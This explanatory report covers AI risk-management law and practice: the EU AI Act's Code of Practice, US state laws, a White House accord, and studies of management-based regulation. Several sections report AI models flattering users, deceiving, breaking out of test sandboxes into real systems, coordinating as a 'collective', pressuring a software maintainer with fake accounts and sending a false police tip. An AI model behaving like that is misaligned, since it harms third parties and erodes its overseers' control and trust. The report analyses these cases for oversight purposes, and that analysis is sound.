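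By Sunday 27 April, the company had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the harm. On Monday it began returning users to the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours and was complete about five days after the model was first released.

OpenAI then changed its release process. It said that problems such as deception, unreliability and an unsuitable personality could now block a release, even if the only evidence was testers' judgement and the user trial looked good. It added tests for sycophancy, planned early trials with volunteers for some updates and promised to announce even subtle changes, with their known limitations. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected users to notice little difference, so a business that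 relied on ChatGPT would have had no warning to retest its own work.

OpenAI had some parts of a risk management programme, namely evaluations, monitoring and a working rollback process. It lacked a limit for this particular harm and a rule giving its expert testers enough influence to delay the release.

### What monitoring misses

OpenAI found its mistake within days because millions of people could see the flattery on their screens, but an applicant whom the CV system ranks too low sees only a rejection. Article 26 requires employers to tell applicants when a high-risk system is used to help make decisions about them, which makes complaints more likely. But an applicant cannot tell from that notice whether the ranking was wrong.

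The employer lacks data on how rejected applicants would have done the job, so it could interview a random sample of low-ranked applicants. But if nearly all the unqualified applicants with a gap rank low, only about 5% of the low-ranked applicants with a gap are qualified, and 100 interviews with them would find about five qualified people. Having independent recruiters read a sample of CVs first is much cheaper, but it still relies on human judgement and can't reveal talent that a CV doesn't show.

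Incident reports have a different weakness, because the companies that file them may be fined. The Act reduces this problem a little by requiring authorities to consider, when setting a fine, whether the company reported the breach itself. A provider that hardly monitors its system will also have little to report, so authorities should not treat a low number of reports as evidence of safety unless they know how hard the provider looked for incidents. The number of audits it ran and alarms it investigated would be more informative.

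The employer can use its fixed set of CVs to detect that the software has changed, but not to find out why. The provider can examine the model but depends on the employer for data about the recruiters, and employers may hesitate to share applicants' details or records of how fast their staff read. Monthly totals of second looks and reversals would avoid most of that difficulty because they need not name anyone. The employer could agree to provide these totals as part of the purchase contract.

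## Programmes for developers of the most capable models

Several governments have given frontier developers separate duties, which apply whatever their customers do with the models, because developers can find and correct dangers that customers would miss. An employer that ranks CVs with a language model can tell from recruiters' monthly totals if the ranking has become unfair, but not whether the model could help someone attack a power grid, which the employer would have no reason to check. The company that trained the model can test for that danger and correct it for every customer at once.

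A law journal article, *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, divides duties along the supply chain by control, foreseeability, benefit and capability. All four criteria assign duties to the developer when the danger comes from what a model can do. The developer chooses the training data, can measure dangerous abilities, earns money from every product built on the model and employs the specialists. The employer in the CV example keeps its own duties because it controls how far its recruiters read.

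Some dangers also arise before a model has any customers. Thieves could copy it from the developer's servers, or staff could use it to build a more powerful successor. In 2026, several models reached real outside systems during testing. Duties that began only at sale would not cover these dangers.

The EU's AI Act applies its strictest model duties to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which broadly means large-scale risk specific to the most advanced models. According to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), a model currently meets this test if its developer used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) to train it. Developers can estimate this number before training, but it is only a rough guide to danger. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's guidance assumed that 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. They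 warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years, and urged the European Commission to update the threshold.

### Article 55 and the Code of Practice

Article 55(1) of the Act requires these developers to evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and attack, according to CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University. Developers of models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, but newer models have no such extension.

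A separate Code of Practice sets out a process for meeting these duties. Signing it is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must still show in some other way that it complies with Article 55. The relevant part, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, starts with a framework. This is the developer's written policy on how it will assess risks, which risks it will accept and what safeguards it will need as its models improve. The developer also estimates when its models will reach the next level of risk, so that it can prepare the safeguards in time.

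The developer must confirm the framework at least two weeks before releasing the model and then give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. The developer reviews the framework every year, or sooner if a serious incident or a new training method casts doubt on it, and records the reason for each change.

**Identifying risks.** Every signatory must consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, describes these four as non-negotiable. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks and write scenarios for each risk they find. The list gives them a firmer starting point than Article 9 gives the provider of the CV system, which has to find its own hazards.

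Evaluations are one part of analysing a model's risks. The developer also collects evidence from outside the model, such as past incidents and expert interviews, then works out how an ability could lead to harm and estimates the probability and severity of that harm. A test might show that a model can answer hard questions about viruses, but the developer still has to judge whether those answers would help someone who has no laboratory. The developer can test this with an uplift study, which compares how well people perform a task with and without the model. The estimate can be a number or a word such as "moderate".

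For each of the four risks, the developer defines measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities, including at least one that the model has not reached. It must also leave a safety margin, because tests may understate what a model can do and safeguards may fail.

Suppose a developer sets a cyber tier at 50 successes in 100 simulated attacks, and its model succeeds in 42. If the testers think skilled users could achieve another 5, and the developer expects planned upgrades to add 6, the total is 53, so the developer should treat the tier as reached even though the measured score is below 50.

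Safeguards can include filters, training the model to refuse dangerous requests, and limiting access to vetted users. They must withstand people who try to get around them. The developer also specifies which attackers its security should keep out, from outside criminals to its own staff. It can skip the security measures if a more capable model is already free to download, since a thief would gain little.

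A signatory may continue developing, selling or using the model only if it has judged the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment, and where necessary restrict, delay, withdraw or recall the model.

The developer explains this decision in a Model Report, which contains the test results, the reasons for accepting the risks and the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold. It also includes at least five randomly chosen samples from each relevant evaluation, so the AI Office can read what the model wrote. The AI Office normally receives the report by the release date. If the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the developer can send the full report up to 15 business days late, as long as it sends an interim version.

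**Monitoring.** During development and after release, the developer runs lighter tests at points set in advance, such as after a certain amount of training. It must generally give outside evaluators free access to its released model and to the version with the fewest safeguards. It may not retaliate against them for publishing their findings and normally cannot delay publication by more than 30 business days. For its most capable models, it generally updates the Model Report at least every six months.

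The incident reporting deadlines match those for high-risk systems, with an additional five-day deadline for reporting a model's involvement in a serious cybersecurity breach, including one in which the model copies itself out of the company's control. The developer sends updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

CSET considers this a minimum standard, but one well beyond industry practice when the Code appeared. It has two notable gaps: developers choose the tiers themselves, and a Model Report is due only when a model goes on sale. A company could use a powerful model internally for months before sending the AI Office a report on it, although the lighter tests would still apply.

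### Four responsibilities inside the company

Commitment 8 of the Code divides the work much as the old bank guidance did:

| Responsibility | Work | Suggested holder |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervise the whole programme | A board committee |
| Ownership | Manage the risks and respond to incidents | Executives such as the heads of research and product |
| Support and monitoring | Help the owners, check their work and conduct risk assessments | An executive such as a chief risk officer |
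| Assurance | Tell the board whether the programme is adequate | The head of internal audit, with outside help where appropriate |

Under this arrangement, the executive in the third row must not also run research or product development. This separates the duty to check an AI model from the wish to release it. Chief AI Officers in US federal agencies lack that separation. A developer that follows the whole arrangement is presumed to have divided responsibilities properly, but it can choose a different one. Smaller companies have simpler options.

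The developer must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. Computing power matters because testers compete for it with the teams training the next model. The Code suggests anonymous staff surveys as one way to find out whether employees feel able to raise concerns.

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, published in October 2026, examines how to interpret these duties. It focuses on how responsibilities are divided, where it found the greatest need for clarification. It combines legal analysis with practices from other safety-critical industries and gives developers a detailed checklist. An inspector could use such a checklist to confirm that a company has a chief risk officer. But to learn whether that officer can stop a release, the inspector would need to see what happened the last time the officer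 objected to one.

### Three state laws

California, New York and Illinois also regulate frontier developers. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting as common to the three laws. The laws' main duties apply to the largest developers, which in California and New York are those with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

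| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Start of 2027 |
| What the developer writes | A public safety framework | A public safety framework | A public safety framework |
| What it must follow | Its own framework | Its own framework | Its own framework |
| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days | Report within 72 hours | Report to the state |
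| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year from 2028 |

The maximum fine for a first violation in New York is $1 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois was the first state to require annual independent audits of developers of the most capable models, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

SB 53 makes a developer's own promises enforceable. The developer's framework must explain how it sets thresholds for catastrophic risk and what it does when a model reaches them. If the developer materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so it can't loosen a limit secretly. It must also send the state's emergency services office regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. These summaries cover part of the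 period before release in which no EU Model Report is due.

A developer can meet much of the European and Californian law with one document. METR, a Californian nonprofit that tests frontier models, drew mainly on the EU Code for its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), and secondarily on SB 53 and existing company policies.

The American Enterprise Institute argues that required transparency is the right place to start, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. But requiring companies to publish their frameworks does not make the frameworks strict. A cautious company could break the law by missing its own demanding target, while a competitor with vague targets complies easily. Illinois's audits may reduce this problem if auditors comment on the targets, though auditors can check whether a company met its targets much more easily than whether those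 targets were strict enough.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, six US companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists them as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which is part of SpaceX. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

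It originally had no deadlines. The companies agreed to some in early December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and should aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

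The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract before anyone had examined a model. The auditors are also due a month before the minimum standards, so at first they may have little to audit against. None of the published deadlines requires a company to set a level of risk at which it would withhold a model.

Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." This fairly describes enforcement. But the accord brings in board committees and outside auditors, which SB 53 does not require, and the White House was considering making the accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

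### A test result that stopped a release

OpenAI shelved the planned October 2026 release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model after internal safety tests, Reuters reported on 28 September (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do.

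OpenAI lacked this step when it released the flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025. In 2026 the company had a test, a standard and someone prepared to act on a bad result, even though that meant giving up a planned product.

OpenAI had also acted on a test before a model was ready for release. On 7 August it announced that it was pausing parts of its Astra model's development after internal evaluations showed significant progress in coding and cybersecurity. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly — 10 Aug–14 Aug 2026* (2026) reports that the model had crossed the company's "critical" cybersecurity threshold. A threshold that applied only at release would have had no effect at that point.

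Neither decision shows how OpenAI would treat a narrower failure, or one in a model it needed more urgently. The company set the standards, ran the tests and decided what to do with the results. Shelving a model is still good evidence that a developer enforces its limits, and better evidence than frameworks whose limits have never caused a delay. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

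### When the tests cause harm

In July 2026 an OpenAI model under test broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The breach surprised OpenAI's staff, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly — 17 Aug–21 Aug 2026* (2026). OpenAI later published detailed reports on it with the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly — 31 Aug–4 Sep 2026* (2026) reports that several models had escaped and worked together as a "collective".

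Other testers had similar failures. Anthropic disclosed four incidents in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet, and the models broke into real systems. Anthropic found that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. In another July test, run by the UK's AI Security Institute, an Anthropic model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute had left internet access on and switched off the model's cyber safeguards. It says no harm resulted.

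Testers often have good reasons to remove a model's safeguards and connect it to the internet. Removing safeguards shows what the model can do at its most dangerous, and customers will connect it to the internet too. Both choices make the test more informative, but they also make any accident more harmful. Each test therefore needs its own small risk assessment, covering what the model could reach, who is watching and how quickly they can stop it.

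In the institute's follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), researchers replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person. The model attacked just as often, although when asked separately it often said that such an attack would be harmful. A warning in the instructions was therefore a poor safeguard. A test machine with no route to the internet is a better one because it does not depend on the model's judgement. Article 9(5)'s preference for design measures over information applies to the laboratory as well as the product.

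OpenAI slowed its model development on 18 August while it overhauled its research and training systems. A month later another research model gained limited internet access, and the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) sets out what OpenAI then changed:

- frontier training runs without live internet access
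- the company's strongest models continually test the barriers around it
- a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt
- a model needs a review before it moves from research to staff use, and another before release.

Anthropic reports in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In one of the actions it found, a model had sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The company took two months to detect and report it. The Code's deadlines would not have prevented such a delay, because they start when a developer becomes aware of its model's involvement. Faster detection requires monitoring the tests themselves.

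Developers may learn less about a model's ordinary use from a test without internet access, because some behaviour appears only in realistic conditions. A copy of the relevant websites on a closed network could restore some of the realism. For the most dangerous tests, accepting a less informative result seems better than putting other people's computers at risk.

### Developers that write their own limits

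The most common criticism of all these programmes is that the developer sets its own limit on acceptable risk, assesses its own model against that limit and can later change the limit. The EU Code requires developers to give reasons for each change, and SB 53 requires them to publish those reasons, but neither sets the limit. Anthropic's risk reports are a useful test of this criticism because METR has repeatedly reviewed parts of them.

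The first concerned the company's February 2026 report, in which Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development was very low. In May, METR (2026) agreed with that conclusion but found that the report's evidence did not adequately support it. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey that was too small and loosely worded, and its summary counted a missing answer as a "no". The reviewers accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including their own evaluations, and would probably have rejected it based on the report's evidence alone.

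Anthropic published its second report in August 2026. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the 186-page document, notes that the company raised its rating for misaligned behaviour in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". The company also disclosed that a gap in its classifiers had gone unnoticed for eleven months. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz credits the company with revealing alarming information that it did not have to disclose.

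If AI greatly accelerates AI research, dangerous abilities could arrive before the safeguards do, so Anthropic's safety policy includes an early warning threshold for such acceleration. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just under 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

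METR could compare the two versions, and it calculated from figures in the private one that a leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that the company had already crossed its own warning threshold.

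An indicator of 1.97 cannot be reliably distinguished from 2. In its wider assessment of Anthropic in October, METR's best estimate was that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before, but the team would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. Given this uncertainty, a developer that wants to stay under a limit of 2 can usually find a reasonable argument that it has. The EU Code's safety margin addresses this problem. Even a 5% margin would have triggered the warning at 1.9.

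On 10 November Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. Its policy allows either basis. Ajeya Cotra of METR had read the policy in much the same way, and *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes her view that the company seemed to have met the threshold already. The outside reviewers and the company therefore ended up with similar views, about three months after the public had read that the factor was still below 2.

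Outsiders cannot easily check who was right, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the reviewers found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the company's reason as protecting confidential information that could help other developers accelerate. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check, but said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. METR said readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

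The reason for the redactions is plausible, since publishing a faster way to train models could increase the danger that the review was meant to assess, but it is also convenient for a company with competitors. The terms of such reviews vary. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of an October review of another section of the August report. That review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), states that Anthropic made no redactions and that the reviewers did not change their conclusions. However, the reviewers had read only the company's report, and readers can rely on a veto having gone unused only when the reviewer says so.

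There are reasonable arguments for letting developers draft the limits, since they know their models best and a numerical limit that legislators set in 2024 would probably be useless by now. The arguments are weaker for also letting developers decide whether they have crossed a limit, based on evidence that nobody else may see. A regulator bound by confidentiality could read that evidence without passing it to competitors. The EU's AI Office already receives Model Reports without redactions, except where national security law requires them. But those reports are due at release, and Anthropic's acceleration involved models it had not released.

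## Evidence on whether required programmes work

Like frontier developers, food processors and chemical plants have a legal duty to write their own safety rules. They have done so since the 1990s, long enough for researchers to measure whether pollution and illness fell. Scholars call this kind of law management-based regulation. It requires an organisation to plan for and manage its own risks, but largely lets it choose the methods.

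### When a planning duty suits the problem

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) compares this approach with two older kinds of rule. Technology-based rules, which specify equipment or steps, work well when firms are alike and change slowly, because one solution then suits nearly all of them. Performance-based rules set a result, such as a limit on workers' exposure to a chemical, and let the firm decide how to achieve it. They work well when the regulator can measure the result cheaply. Management-based regulation has the strongest case when neither condition holds.

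Meat processing is their clearest example. US inspectors used to look at carcasses and smell them, a method called "poke and sniff", which cannot detect microbes. Laboratory tests can detect them, but processors must sometimes ship meat before the results arrive. Plants also differ too much for one technical rule to suit them all. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) therefore required meat and poultry processors to adopt Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points (HACCP). Each firm identifies the hazards at every stage of production and chooses the points where it can control them. It sets a limit at each point, monitors the process and corrects it when a reading crosses the limit.

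The CV-ranking system only partly fits this account. Providers and employers vary widely, which counts against a single technical rule. But the provider can measure the 12-point difference between applicants with and without a career gap, so a regulator could set an outcome target for that part of the problem. How many people lose an interview also depends on how far down the ranking recruiters read, which an authority cannot easily observe. Regulators can combine the approaches, as the USDA did by adding limits for *Salmonella* and *E. coli* to the planning duty.

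### Why a firm might prefer not to plan

Some firms would plan without a law, because planning can save them money. Coglianese and Lazer model the decision in two stages. The firm first decides whether to pay for planning, without knowing what it will find, and then decides whether to act on what it found. The regulator's task depends on which of these stages is already profitable for the firm.

| Does planning pay for the firm? | Does acting on the plan pay? | What the regulator must enforce | Example |
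|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Nothing | The EU's voluntary environmental management scheme |
| No | Yes | Planning | A Massachusetts law on reducing the use of toxic chemicals |
| Yes | No | Action, and enough openness to check the plan | Environmental plans that cost more than the firm expected |
| No | No | Both | Food safety |

They consider the last case the most common. The CV system is probably an example, because the provider would have to pay to retrain the model, but the applicants who would benefit are not its customers.

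Their figures also show how enforcement can discourage firms from looking for problems. Suppose planning has a 10% chance of revealing a change that saves the firm $1 million. The expected gain is 0.1 × $1 million = $100,000, so the firm will plan if planning costs less than that. Now add a 10% chance that planning reveals a hazard which the regulator would force the firm to fix for $2 million:

0.1 × $1 million − 0.1 × $2 million = −$100,000.

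The firm now expects to lose money by planning, even before paying for the planning itself. If planning costs $50,000, the expected penalty for not planning must exceed $150,000 to make planning the better choice financially. If the regulator caught one offender in a hundred, the fine would have to exceed $15 million. A provider that suspects its CV system penalises career gaps faces a similar choice, because a test would create a record of a defect that it then has to repair.

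### Pollution and food

A fall in toxic chemical use or damage claims does not, on its own, show how much of the fall a law caused. Massachusetts reported that its firms used 41% less toxic material in 1999 than in 1990, and it credited its planning law with part of the reduction. But many nearby states without a comparable law also reduced toxic emissions faster than the national average. Damage claims in the chemical industry fell by 40% between 1987 and 1997, but the main federal rule on managing chemical processes dates from 1992, halfway through that period.

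Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, used a stronger design. Only fourteen US states adopted planning laws for toxic chemicals in the 1990s, so Bennear could compare changes at plants that were subject to the laws with changes at plants that were not, using data on just over 31,000 plants. Plants subject to the laws had larger decreases in the total weight of toxic chemicals they released. They were also more likely to reduce pollution at its source, for example by using less of a chemical. Bennear calls the effect "measurable", which does not mean that it was large.

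The comparison removes nationwide trends, such as cleaner technology reaching every state. It is less able to remove differences between states, since a state that passes a planning law may also be stricter in other ways. Plants also report their own releases to the federal inventory that Bennear used, so a plant that starts measuring properly may appear to pollute more than one that guesses. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, which also uses the different dates on which states adopted their programmes, finds strong evidence that such programmes can affect pollution. But it cautions that closer monitoring could raise or lower reported pollution, depending on whether regulators can verify the figures.

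Illness is harder for a firm to misreport, because doctors and public health agencies record it independently. *The economic impact of the Food and Drug Administration's Final Juice HACCP Rule* (Minor and Parrett, 2017) examines a 2001 rule that required juice producers to write hazard plans. It uses a difference-in-differences method, which compares changes in a group affected by a rule with changes in an unaffected group. Using data from 1998 to 2008, Minor and Parrett estimate that the rule prevented between 462 and 508 illnesses a year. They also find that its benefits compare favourably with its estimated cost. The data end about seven years after the rule, so they cannot show whether firms maintain their plans for longer.

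The Mercatus Center's *Federal Regulation of Food Safety* criticises the juice rule, arguing that only apple and orange juice were causing problems and that the solution was pasteurisation, not HACCP. It cites an FDA forecast of $23 million in recurring costs, which, if annual, comes to between $45,000 and $50,000 for each illness that Minor and Parrett think the rule prevented. This objection is consistent with Coglianese and Lazer's account, because a technical rule is better where one known fix suits every producer. Hiring software has no known fix equivalent to pasteurisation.

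The meat and poultry programme would have looked like a failure if judged only by its paperwork, but its results were encouraging. The USDA reviewed 47 plants in depth in 2000 and 2001, slightly less than 1% of those it inspects. It found significant violations in 44 of them and incomplete hazard analyses in 42. Yet *Salmonella* in the products it sampled fell by roughly 10% to 60%, depending on the type of meat, compared with the period before the programme. Coglianese and Lazer stress that such figures do not control for other causes. The department's limits on *Salmonella* may have contributed to the fall, or firms may have cleaned up their plants without finishing their documents.

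### Applying the idea to AI

Coglianese and Crum (2025) argue in *Leashes, not guardrails* that management-based regulation suits AI because AI systems vary in design and use, and change quickly. A fixed rule can therefore fail to prevent the harm it targets. If a law banned race as an input, a model could still learn to discriminate by race using postcodes, and the ban might stop developers from using data on race to detect the problem.

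They accept that fixed rules suit some narrow tasks. An AI-assisted car brake can take the same test as any other brake, and a law could require a chatbot to give details of a crisis line when a user asks about self-harm. For everything else, they want firms to plan, test, monitor and correct, with regulators or outside auditors checking the work. They leave open which uses should trigger the duty, how detailed it should be and what information auditors should see.

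Coglianese and Crum give, as one example, a self-driving test car that struck and killed a woman crossing a dark road in Arizona in 2018. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but failed to classify her correctly, and the person supervising the car was allegedly watching television on a phone. Coglianese and Crum suggest that an outside reviewer of the company's safety plan might have asked for more tests at night. This is plausible, but it is a hindsight judgement about a single accident.

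Evidence that laws requiring risk management programmes reduce harm comes from pollution control and food safety, including studies by Bennear and by Minor and Parrett. The comparison with AI is weaker because governments already counted toxic releases and foodborne illnesses, whereas no public agency counts the qualified people whom hiring software wrongly rejects.

Other writers question the approach more generally. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) rejects the assumption that organisations can list the harms of AI and reduce them one by one. This objection is strong for harms that arise from many systems interacting, such as several employers' rankings all excluding the same people, but fixing a harm that a provider has already measured can still be worthwhile. *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (2023) criticises the EU's draft AI Act for its heavy reliance on human oversight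 and its weak treatment of input data, and urges legislators to take liability seriously. Liability can give firms a reason to prevent harm, but a rejected applicant who does not know that software ranked her is unlikely to sue.

### A test inside the US government

In April 2025 Vought's memorandum, M-25-21, gave federal agencies a year to adopt seven minimum practices for high-impact AI, the uses that strongly affect people's rights or safety. An agency must:

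- test the system before deployment and plan how to reduce its risks
- write an impact assessment and keep it up to date
- monitor the system for harmful effects, including those caused by a change in how staff use it
- train the people who operate it and assess their skills
- provide suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe
- give people who suffer from a decision a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate
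- let users and the public give feedback, where appropriate, and take it into account.

The memorandum is a fairly pure example of management-based regulation because it does not specify how accurate a system must be or set a maximum number of successful appeals. An agency that ranked job applicants would have to test the ranking and offer appeals where appropriate, but it would set its own limit on wrongful rejections.

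By 3 April 2026 agencies had to document these practices or safely stop using the AI, unless they had a waiver or the use was a pilot. A pilot must be limited in scale and duration and certified by the Chief AI Officer. People must be able to opt out of the pilot where possible, and the agency must apply the minimum practices as far as it can. A waiver covers one or more practices for a particular system, and the Chief AI Officer can revoke it at any time. The memorandum does not cover national security systems, and intelligence agencies do not have to follow the minimum practices.

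FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes the compliance of 28 agencies in the weeks after the deadline. The Department of Veterans Affairs had the fullest record, with all nine compliance fields completed in its public inventory for 90 deployed high-impact uses, including software that helps staff review colonoscopies and breast examinations. It also moved four uses back to pre-deployment or retired them, so the requirements no longer applied to them. The Department of Labor had only one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information from documents, and said it had paused or ended anything that didn't meet the requirements.

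Agencies' statements did not always match their inventories. A NASA spokesperson said its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, but the agency's inventory recorded that monitoring was still in development and the independent review was not complete. The State Department had met some requirements for its two remaining uses, but gave no information about an appeal process for either. The General Services Administration said it had not had to end any use for non-compliance, although its inventory did not sort uses by risk.

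Two agencies shortened their lists of high-impact uses by reclassifying some of them. The Department of Energy removed Microsoft's Copilot and Copilot Studio, both at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, from the high-impact class. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) removed a records management system, while its one deployed high-impact use had not yet met every requirement. These decisions may well be correct, at least for an office assistant used in ordinary drafting. But they came around the deadline and freed the agencies from the requirements for those uses with no downside to the agencies, so the reasons for reclassifying matter more than the new labels.

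Waivers were rare. The Department of Energy had one, in which the Chief AI Officer waived the independent review of a tool that searches documents at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The inventory did not class the tool as high-impact, so it is unclear why it needed a waiver.

The departments of Transportation, Commerce, Justice, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services had posted no updated inventory and did not respond to FedScoop. Homeland Security had been working under a partial government shutdown for more than 50 days. It also runs one of the most controversial systems, an app called Mobile Fortify that agents use to photograph people and check their faces against a database. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, pointed out that agencies had known of broadly similar requirements since March 2024.

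A department that publishes nothing may still have followed the minimum practices, just as a New York City employer without a public bias audit may be following the city's law. But in April 2026 the public could not tell whether some of the riskiest uses met those practices or should have stopped.

### Documents, practices and harm

A programme can succeed at completing documents, changing what people do or reducing harm, and success at one does not guarantee the next.

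| Outcome | Pollution and food | US federal agencies, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Documents completed | Most of the meat and poultry plants in the USDA's in-depth reviews had incomplete hazard analyses | Veterans Affairs completed its fields; at least five departments posted no update |
| Practices changed | Plants under planning laws did more to reduce pollution at its source | Veterans Affairs pulled back or retired four uses |
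| Harm reduced | Larger falls in toxic releases; about 460 to 510 fewer juice-related illnesses a year | The survey did not measure it |

The federal evidence therefore covers the first outcome and a little of the second. Even the four uses at Veterans Affairs are uncertain evidence, because an agency can retire a system for reasons unrelated to its risks. The inventory also does not show whether the remaining 90 uses became safer or whether staff only described what they were already doing.

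The required appeals will produce data on how often human reviewers reverse decisions made with AI. If the agencies published these reversal rates and the number of decisions, researchers could test whether the required practices work by comparing uses that adopted them early with uses that adopted them late, as Bennear compared states. A falling reversal rate would not be enough evidence on its own, because it could also mean that fewer people knew they could appeal.

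### When programmes become box-ticking

The most common practical objection to required programmes is that organisations will fill in forms and change nothing. For example, a firm could mark an independent review of a medical system as "completed" in seconds, when a real review could take weeks. Supporters of management-based regulation take this objection seriously. Coglianese and Lazer warned in 2003 that firms may "go through the motions", and Coglianese and Crum repeat the warning for AI.

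In the studies that found real improvements, someone could measure the outcome without relying on the firm's plan. The juice study used public health records, and the USDA took its own samples of meat. The pollution studies are in between, because plants reported their own releases but had to give a quantity, which is easier to question than a statement that risks are under control. Where nobody measures the result, a regulator has little to judge except the plan.

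The regulator also needs staff who can judge whether a plan is any good. The USDA had inspectors at every meat plant it regulated, but most could only check whether a firm was following its plan, not whether the plan covered the right hazards. Officials in the two largest inspection offices said that reviewing every plan could take them up to five more years. The FDA inspected seafood processors about once a year. In about half of these visits, the product line the FDA had chosen to inspect was not running, so the inspector could only read the paperwork. Three years into that programme, most seafood processors still had plans that broke the rules, although the FDA found that sanitation had improved.

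An AI authority would face the same difficulty. An official without training in statistics could confirm that the CV system's risk file contains an error test, but might not notice that 1,000 CVs per group are too few to support the test's conclusion.

Firms' own interests also affect whether required programmes work. In one survey, about 80% of facilities under the Massachusetts law reported carrying out at least some of the projects in their plans. The law requires firms only to write a plan, and lets them keep it from the public, which seems to make it easy to treat planning as a formality. But using fewer chemicals can save money, so firms that found savings had a reason to act. The facilities were reporting on themselves, and some may have carried out only a small part of their plans. Still, the results suggest that a planning duty can work without strict enforcement when firms profit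 from acting on the plan. Removing a hiring system's penalty for career gaps may help an employer find good staff, but that benefit is harder to see than a lower chemical bill.

Voluntary schemes provide weaker evidence. Government Executive's *Assessing the New Regulatory Regime* (2008) describes research by Michael Toffel and Jodi Short on an EPA programme in which facilities committed to police themselves. On average, the facilities that joined had fewer abnormal events that caused toxic pollution, and regulators scrutinised them less. Companies that volunteer may already be more careful than others, so a duty on everyone might have a smaller effect. Reduced scrutiny also gives careless companies a reason to volunteer.

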